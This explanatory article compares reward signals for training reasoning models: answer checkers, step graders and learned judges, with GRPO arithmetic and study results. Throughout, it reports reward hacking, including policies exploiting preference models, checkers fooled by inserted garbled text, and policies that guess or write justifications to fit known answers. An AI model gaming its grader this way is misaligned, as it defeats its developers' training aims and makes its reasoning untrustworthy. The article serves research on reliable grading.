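# Reward signals for reasoning: answer checkers, step graders and learned judges compared

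## How a model's reasoning is graded during training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further in stages to behave as they want. One of those stages is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model writes solutions to problems in mathematics, programming or science, each solution receives a score, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous in 2024 and early 2025. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that developers now train most open reasoning models this way.

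The model being trained is called the *policy*, one complete solution sampled from it is a *rollout*, and the solution's score is the *reward*. A *grader* is anything that turns a solution into a reward, whether a short program that compares two numbers or a second language model as large as the policy. The reward is the policy's only information about what the designer wants, so if the grader rewards something the designer did not want, the policy learns that too.

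### The training loop

In each training step, the policy makes a group of attempts at a problem, called rollouts, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The grader assigns each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the tokens in higher-reward attempts more likely and those in lower-reward attempts less likely. The next step starts with new problems and the slightly changed policy.

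The main experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a model named R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at every step. Grading more than five million rollouts requires an automatic grader. For mathematics, the reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, and did not constrain the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

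The algorithm behind that run was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard to push, because problems differ in difficulty: Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, points out that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, deals with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem:

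$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. $A_i$ is the *advantage*, which determines whether training makes the rollout more or less likely, and how strongly.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses groups of eight rollouts. If a grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts two of the eight, the mean reward is 0.25. Each accepted rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each rejected one is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. An accepted rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and a rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, and the eight advantages sum to zero before rounding.

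*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that the formula simplifies for all-or-nothing rewards. If the grader accepts a share $p$ of the group, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for an accepted rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a rejected one.

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
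| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. A lone success on a hard problem gets the largest positive advantage, so mistakenly accepting a wrong answer also has the most effect there.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. An elegant step, a redundant step and a wrong step all get +1.73 if the grader accepts the solution that contains them. The algorithm limits each update in two ways. It gives no further credit for changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and it subtracts a penalty for drift away from a reference copy of the model. Under idealized assumptions, Mroueh proved that GRPO gives the policy a higher rate of accepted solutions than the reference model had. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof holds for any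 all-or-nothing reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Three families of grader

An *outcome verifier* grades a solution only by its result, which may be the final answer, the results of running a program against its tests, or a proof assistant's check of a formal proof. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the usual name for training with such verifiers, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is a fixed amount if the result is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the verifier is usually a *rule-based checker*, a program that extracts the answer from an agreed place in the response and compares it with a reference answer. Hand-written rules miss some equivalent answers, such as 90° and 0.5π, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025).

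A *model-based answer checker* makes that comparison with a language model, which can recognize such pairs. It is still an outcome verifier, because it judges whether the answer matches the reference and does not count errors in the derivation against a matching answer. But like the other learned graders, it produces its verdicts from trained weights. Huang and colleagues got such checkers to approve wrong responses by inserting empty characters and garbled text, which would not affect a program that compares two expressions.

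A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* adapted GRPO to use these scores. The algorithm normalizes them across all the steps in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. A bad step therefore lowers the advantage of its own tokens and those before it, but not those after it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs trained on labels for whether a step is correct from those trained on estimates of how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer.

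A *learned judge* assesses a solution as a whole. The older kind, the *preference model*, is trained on pairs of responses labelled by which one people or models prefer. DeepSeek used one to reward helpfulness in general conversation, but used no neural reward models for reasoning problems because its engineers had seen policies exploit them. Newer judges are language models that developers prompt or train for the task, often with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and GRPO, otherwise unchanged, uses the average as the reward. A response that meets six of eight criteria therefore gets 0.75.

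Papers use the term "outcome reward model" in two ways. Liu and colleagues use it for a learned judge that gives a whole solution a single score. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any reward that depends only on the final answer.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and flawed reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed. The table shows the reward each family of graders would give in these four cases if it applied its own criteria without error.

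| Solution | Outcome verifier | Process reward model | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | Full reward | Credit for every step | Full reward |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | Full reward | Credit for the sound steps only | Reduced reward; the criteria decide by how much |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | Nothing | Credit for every step except a final slip | Most of the reward, if the criteria allow partial credit |
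| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | Nothing | Credit for the steps before the error | Little or nothing |

Valid reasoning from a problem's premises cannot lead to a wrong answer. A solution described as having valid reasoning but a wrong answer is really a good derivation with a copying error in the last line, a careful solution to a misread question, or a right answer that a faulty answer key marks as wrong.

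These reward signals differ most in how they treat a *flawed correct solution*, which reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. Researchers disagree about how common such solutions are. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports extremely few on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Mang and colleagues call the underlying errors pervasive in the model they studied.

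Mang and colleagues illustrate one type with an old piece of bad arithmetic. Striking out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is nonsense. Striking out the 5s in 15/54 also leaves 1/4, when the true value is 5/18. Apart from trivial cases such as final zeros, the method works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) gives a way to find more such fractions. People can also let the error pass. In the paper's foreword, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students, and no one objected for more than a minute and a half.

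An answer checker gives full reward because the final answer, 1/4, matches the reference. A judge should mark the cancellation down if its rubric asks for division by a common factor. A step grader should reject the cancellation too, but this depends on its training. A PRM that has learned to estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer could well score the cancellation highly, because the solution has already reached 1/4. To learn to reject it, the PRM would need training labels for whether the step is valid.

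Suppose that two rollouts in the group of eight reach 1/4, one by dividing both numbers by 16 and the other by cancelling the sixes, and the rest give wrong answers. The answer checker accepts both, and each gets +1.73. A grader that rejects the cancellation accepts only the valid solution, which then gets +2.65. The cancelling solution gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so the update on the same text reverses direction.

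Training on a varied set of problems should eliminate the trick without a step grader, because the trick fails on nearly every other fraction. The same seems true of other bad methods that succeed by luck. Variety helps less when the policy fits its reasoning to an answer it already has. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a policy that retrieves or guesses the answer first and then writes a plausible justification. An answer checker will accept these responses as long as the answers are right, however varied the problems are.

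### False accepts, false rejects and the true reward

Whether the answer checker made a mistake over 16/64 depends on what the designer was after. The *true reward* is what the designer wants to reward, as opposed to what the grader pays for. A *false accept* is a reward for a solution that should not get one, and a *false reject* is a refusal to reward a solution that should. Gupta and Joshi write the true reward as $r^*$ and the grader's as $\tilde{r}$, which gives two error rates:

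$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Both rates are conditional on $r^*$, and the designer has to choose $r^*$ before anyone can measure either. Most studies set it to the correctness of the final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that this is already a choice, and that the same verdict can change from correct to mistaken under another one. Three attempts at 16/64 show how, if a copying slip does not count as a flaw in the reasoning:

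| Solution | Grader's verdict | If the designer wants right answers | If the designer wants valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the sixes, answers 1/4 | Answer checker accepts | Correct | False accept |
| Cancels the sixes, answers 1/4 | Step grader rejects | False reject | Correct |
| Divides by 16, miscopies the result as 1/5 | Answer checker rejects | Correct | False reject |
| Divides by 16, miscopies the result as 1/5 | Step grader approves the derivation | False accept | Correct |
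| Divides by 16, answers "one quarter" | Rule-based checker rejects | False reject | False reject |

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, measured final-answer error separately from "trace error", meaning error in the reasoning. It recommends rewarding outcomes where right answers are enough and a reliable, complete check of the result exists, and using process feedback where the reasoning also has to be right. Its example of the second case is question answering, because a reader can hardly rely on an answer without seeing the sources that led to it.

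Papers use "false positive" in two senses. Gupta and Joshi use it for a grader's mistake, typically accepting a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues and *TinyV* (2025) likewise use "false negatives" for right answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Elsewhere, a false positive is a solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning, even though the checker that accepted it worked as intended. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses the term this way, as do Mang and colleagues and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

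The two usages can produce very different figures for similar material. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with no false positives on MATH-500. In the 2022 paper, one model had an estimated false positive rate of 8% on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. These figures do not conflict, because the checker's rate is a share of the solutions with wrong answers, while the 8% is a share of the solutions with right answers.

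*Reward hacking* means raising the grader's score without doing better at the intended task. It requires grading errors that the policy can learn to trigger, such as those tied to a format or keyword in its response, rather than random ones. A false accept of this kind is an *exploitable error*, and Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that these errors damage training far more than random ones do. Mang and colleagues also describe solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning as reward hacking, which fits only if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers.

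Designers can't measure the true reward during training; if they could, they would use it as the grader. Researchers use a second grader that they trust more as a stand-in. Huang and colleagues plotted the reward from their checkers against an "oracle" reward from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and treated a widening gap between the two as the sign of hacking. Their oracle also judged answers, so it could expose a policy that was rewarded for wrong ones. It would not have flagged a policy that reached a right answer by an invalid step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

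## The case for checking only the final answer

A grader that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Defenders of this approach accept that because the check takes little compute, nobody has to label steps, the policy can use any method that works, and a comparison with a known answer is harder to game than a neural network's score. They also expect invalid methods to disappear during training because they produce fewer right answers over many problems.

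Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took the usual setup for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a preference model scores each response, and put a checking function in the preference model's place. The fixed reward for a correct response was 10. Half of their 29,946 training prompts were problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The gains in mathematics were mostly modest:

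| Model size | GSM8K, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 84.3% → 87.6% | 42.0% → 43.7% |
| 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.5% | 62.3% → 63.0% |
| 405 billion | 94.2% → 95.5% | 59.9% → 67.3% |

The 70-billion-parameter run used 400,000 rollouts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used more than five million and showed that the same kind of reward could improve a model much further.

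### From response to reward

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "the probability is 2/4." A rule-based checker turns the response into a reward in three stages.

1. **Extraction.** The prompt asks for the answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program looks there. Models often ignore the instruction, so checkers have fallbacks. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues take the last number in the response. For MATH they try three patterns, one of which is the text between the last two dollar signs, the usual markers around a formula. Using all three patterns instead of one raised some models' reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change in the models.
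2. **Normalization.** The program strips whatever does not affect the value, such as the full stop after 2/4 or the dollar signs around a formula.
3. **Comparison.** The texts "2/4" and "1/2" differ, so a checker that compares only text would reject the answer. A numeric comparison evaluates both to 0.5 and accepts it, usually within some tolerance. Answers that contain variables need symbolic algebra: the program subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero, as it does for $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$. DeepSeek used SymPy, a free algebra library, to compare expressions when it selected R1-Zero's correct solutions as training examples for R1.

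Any of these stages can fail, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the checker then usually rejects a right answer written in an unexpected form.

Many different programs can solve the same programming problem, so the grader runs the submitted program on hidden inputs and compares its output with the expected output. The hard part is getting good tests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made tests for 7,655 contest problems whose original tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions time out. The engineers then ran known correct submissions to find and remove invalid tests, and kept tests that known incorrect submissions failed. Filtering with incorrect submissions makes it harder for a wrong program to pass, but it can only select for the kinds of mistake that appear in the collected submissions.

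DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Using an answer checker therefore limits which problems the model can practise on, as well as how it is graded.

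### Cost and resistance to gaming

A rule-based checker doesn't load a model, so it needs no GPU memory. It can still be slow, particularly when it runs programs, so DeepSeek ran the checks while the policy was generating its next solutions. DeepSeek estimated that renting the hardware to train R1-Zero would have cost $202,000. Using a step grader or learned judge would have cost more, because a second neural network would have had to run on every rollout.

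DeepSeek avoided neural graders mainly because it feared reward hacking, and also because it did not want to keep retraining a grader as the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses. In its published example of hacking, R1 was trained against a preference model that rewarded helpfulness, and as training continued, the reward rose while performance on programming contest problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

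Lambert and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. On GSM8K, they trained some models on the checker's reward alone and others on the checker's reward plus a preference model's score, at six strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The checker alone did better, and the added score made results noisier. One of their headings advises, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM" (the reward model). They also found that a checker does not prevent every kind of over-training. When they weakened the drift penalty, models tended to move further from their starting point and their average score across all evaluations fell. A model could therefore get worse at things the checker did not test, even if the checker judged every answer correctly.

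Both pieces of evidence concern preference models, and neither tells us much about a grader trained to find mistakes in a derivation. DeepSeek did try step grading, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with it:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a given step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people are too expensive at scale.
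- A learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found PRMs useful for picking the best of several finished solutions, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. It gives no measurements for this comparison and cautions that its own failure with PRMs does not show that they cannot work. The first two problems seem more solid to me than the third because they follow from what a step grader has to do. The third is a prediction about every learned step grader, for which DeepSeek cites earlier work on reward models.

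DeepSeek also accepts some uses of a neural network as a grader. It considers a language model that compares a short answer with a reference answer to be robust against hacking, and it used its V3 model this way to select some of R1's supervised training data. In an example prompt, it instructed V3 to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The company is therefore arguing for checking against a trusted reference, and rules are one way to do that. But a reference may not be enough to prevent hacking, since the model-based checkers that Huang and colleagues fooled also had the reference answer.

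### Freedom to find a method

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first giving it worked solutions to imitate, hypothesizing that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". People usually write up a solution after finding it, and leave out the false starts and the checking. A model that imitates those write-ups gets few examples of how to notice and fix an error.

R1-Zero was rewarded only for its answers and their layout, and during training its solutions grew longer and included more checking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. An answer checker does not penalize a mistake that the policy later corrects, whereas a step grader that marks down every incorrect step would,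 and might teach the policy to avoid exploring.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning created these habits, since it may have amplified behaviour that the base model already produced occasionally. The base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in it included answers generated by OpenAI's models.

The freedom also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer text they can read.

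### The success-rate argument

An answer checker's reward does not depend on the reasoning that led to the answer. The main reason to think this matters little is that if valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, rewarding right answers favors valid reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

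Let $s_V$ be the probability that a solution with valid reasoning has the right answer, and $s_F$ the same probability for a solution with flawed reasoning. The argument assumes

$$s_V > s_F$$

If a share $q$ of the rollouts have valid reasoning, the average reward in a large group is $\mu = q s_V + (1-q) s_F$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. GRPO's average advantages are then

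$$\bar{A}_V = \frac{(1-q)(s_V - s_F)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_F = -\frac{q(s_V - s_F)}{\sigma}$$

So long as the inequality holds and the group contains both kinds of solution, the first number is positive and the second negative. Training therefore makes valid reasoning more common, although the grader never examined it. The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two success rates. Here are four invented cases in which 30% of the rollouts have valid reasoning:

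| Kind of problem | $s_V$ | $s_F$ | Average advantage, valid | Average advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hard to guess | 0.90 | 0.05 | +1.29 | −0.55 |
| Four answer options | 0.90 | 0.25 | +0.92 | −0.39 |
| Policy already knows the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy knows the answer, and careful derivations often slip or run out of space | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.53 | +0.23 |

Valid reasoning should nearly always give the right answer, apart from slips, length limits and checker errors. The inequality is therefore most likely to fail when flawed reasoning also nearly always gives the right answer. This happens when the policy has memorized the answer and writes a justification to fit it, as *The Policy Cliff* describes. Guessing narrows the gap but may not close it. R1's science questions had between four and eight options, so a blind guess would have been right 12.5% to 25%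 of the time. On an AIME problem, which has a thousand possible answers, it would be right 0.1% of the time.

Defenders can reduce both dangers by choosing new problems with answers that are hard to guess. R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, held after its training, which is some evidence that its ability does not rest on recall. But this result does not show how often the policy recalled answers to its training problems, or whether the reasoning behind its correct test answers was valid.

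The theorem also puts all flawed reasoning into one class. By the same algebra, a method that succeeds at rate $s$ has an average advantage of $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, so training favours every method that beats the group's average, valid or not. For example, on a hard question with four options, a policy might try to derive the answer in 80% of its rollouts and succeed in a tenth of those, then guess in the other 20% and be right a quarter of the time. The average reward is 0.13, which gives guessing an average advantage of +0.36 and attempted derivation −0.09. The few valid derivations do get positive advantages, as the theorem predicts, but training also shifts the policy from attempting derivations towards guessing. I think this is the more realistic way for the argument to fail, since it doesn't require memorized answers, only problems that are too hard for the policy and too easy to guess.

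Wen and colleagues accept that untrained base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. They also say that even DeepSeek-V3, whose base version was R1's starting point, is not close enough to the ideal case in which $s_V$ is 1 and $s_F$ is 0. To test their prediction, they compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-based training. They gave each version up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and valid reasoning. The trained version did better at every number of attempts. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks. The result supports the theorem, but the strength of that support depends on the judge's accuracy. Defenders of answer checking prefer to leave learned graders like this one out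 of training, but they needed one here to show that answer checking improves reasoning.

### One reward for a long solution

A separate objection is that a single reward at the end carries very little information. R1-Zero's solutions could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, but each received only one reward. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that under outcome supervision, the learner observes every step but isn't told which steps were correct. It has to infer that from how outcomes differ between solutions. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls estimating the advantage the main difficulty in training on long solutions.

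*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates how many more examples it takes to train a verifier without step labels. The final result alone doesn't show which of $n$ steps is the bad one, so finding it means searching all $n$. Under the paper's assumptions, including that the steps are not redundant, reaching a given accuracy without step labels takes more examples by a factor that grows as $n/\ln n$. The value of $n/\ln n$ is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

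Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that the handicap is smaller than people had feared. The worry was that the amount of data needed might grow exponentially with the number of steps. They show that a learner can take solutions with only a total reward, find the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals, and then train as if it had been given step rewards all along. With $N$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating how good a policy is grows no faster than

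$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $C$ measures how far the policy's steps depart from those in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. To keep this bound the same when solutions become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many solutions. This growth is large but polynomial, and a factor of $n/\ln n$ grows much more slowly, so the two results are compatible.

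The theorem is also narrower than the dispute, because it compares two ways of learning to maximize the same total reward. If that total depends only on whether the answer is right, the recovered step rewards will reflect how much each step contributes to a right answer, so an invalid step that helps reach the right answer would still score well.

In practice, training succeeded anyway. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that GRPO worked better than one might expect because, unlike proximal policy optimization (PPO), it doesn't have to predict the final reward from a partial solution. That prediction is especially hard when the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. With its usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, but it nearly caught up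 after careful tuning.

Giving credit to a whole solution is crude, but over millions of rollouts the credit for useless steps should average out, because those steps appear in failures as well as successes. Averaging doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, because that group provides no training signal. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 98%.

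In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and the company got substantial gains only from 32 billion upwards. DeepSeek attributes this to the small models' limited capacity, because they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. But size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after similar training, against 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions.

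Smaller models did better by imitating a stronger model than by training on answer rewards. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with answer rewards for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while one of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. Imitation provides a target for every token, a much denser signal than a reward for the final answer. But it requires a stronger model to imitate, and R1 got its ability largely from answer rewards.

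### What open models use

R1's training adds fine-tuning and preference models to the rule-based reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes four stages. Developers first fine-tune the base model on a small set of readable solutions, then apply reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards. They then fine-tune the model again. The final stage keeps the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and adds preference models for helpfulness and safety. The survey argues that the preference models are safe to add at that point because the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

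Other groups began to reproduce R1 within weeks of its release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those efforts, treats GRPO with rule-based rewards as the published starting point, but notes that researchers had done little work on how best to design the reward. DAPO, a widely used open recipe, keeps the answer-based reward and discards groups in which every rollout gets the same score, so that computation goes to problems the model can learn from.

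In a survey of studies published up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi find that most open reasoning models are still trained by checking their final answers. But developers are now extending reinforcement learning to medicine, the sciences and open-ended writing. Reference answers in these areas are often missing or incomplete, so developers rely on rubrics and language-model judges.

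## The case for grading every step

Defenders of process reward models (PRMs) argue that scoring every step, instead of only the answer, should make learning more efficient because it shows where a solution went wrong. They also argue that it rewards the policy for reasoning in ways that people endorse, rather than for reaching the right answer by any method.

Locating errors is useful even to a designer who wants only right answers. The argument about endorsed methods matters to a designer who also wants valid reasoning, and it holds only if the step scores reflect whether the steps are valid. Many PRMs get their step labels from final answers, which helps locate errors but does little to ensure valid reasoning.

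### Locating errors and rewarding endorsed methods

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that locating errors matters most on hard problems. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that another one failed adds little information. If 95% of attempts fail, the verdict "wrong" carries about 0.07 bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, identifying that step adds about 3.3 bits.

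*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, makes a safety argument for rewarding reasoning steps that people approve of. A right answer is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a policy may learn to exploit it. Rewarding approved steps is more direct, and it should also produce reasoning that people can follow. The paper gives the example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which could raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage that kind of steering.

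One drawback of grading every step is that people have to understand the method. Developers can train a model to lay out computer chips using measured power consumption and chip area, but grading each step of the layout would take detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues also warn that written steps don't necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network, so a grader can approve every step without having seen how the model got its answer.

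### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback with process feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome feedback, they prompted the model with five examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on the solutions with right answers, and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they fine-tuned it on worked solutions written by people.

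They also trained two reward models. The *outcome model* learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Unlike an answer checker, it reads the reasoning and has no reference answer. The PRM learned from people's step labels on 1,560 solutions. At test time, either one of these models or a majority vote chose among 96 new solutions. For each system, annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had right answers.

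| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
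| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The abstract reports that reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this drop doesn't show that step labels work better. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, an earlier and much larger Google model with 540 billion parameters, which had seen only a few examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from the system with the outcome model. The PRM's 3.8% is statistically indistinguishable from it, since the annotators disagreed enough to put the 3.4% figure anywhere from 0% to 6.8%.

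The outcome model did well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training the prompted model on the outcome model's scores instead of on answer checks reduced flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. A grader that reads the reasoning can therefore improve it without step labels, at least in grade-school mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

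Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, written by a version of GPT-4. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

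They tested the PRM with *best-of-N* selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the grader picks the one it scores highest, and a checker tests whether that solution's answer is right. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat an outcome model and majority voting at every value of N, and its lead grew with N. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than the model's training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

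The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- whether the final answer was right;
- whether the large PRM approved every step;
- which steps the large PRM approved, up to the first one it rejected.

Each kind of label gave better selection than the one before. Judging the whole solution corrects the labels of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Step labels then add only the location of the error, so their further gain is the cleanest evidence that locating errors helps. This evidence only covers choosing among finished solutions, because OpenAI did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote them.

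Lightman and colleagues attribute the near tie in the 2022 experiment to its small number of step labels. In their own data, too, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels are expensive, and good ones are hard to get even from people hired for the job. OpenAI admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. Developers have since turned to generating labels automatically, using sampled continuations and stronger models.

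In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to label steps using continuations of the solution. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the reference answer. Their "hard" rule labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while their "soft" rule uses the share of continuations that do. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without any human step labels.

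Testing every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from a method called OmegaPRM. Training needs only the location of the first error, so a binary search can test the middle step and then continue in whichever half contains that error. For a wrong solution with 16 steps, this takes four tests instead of 16.

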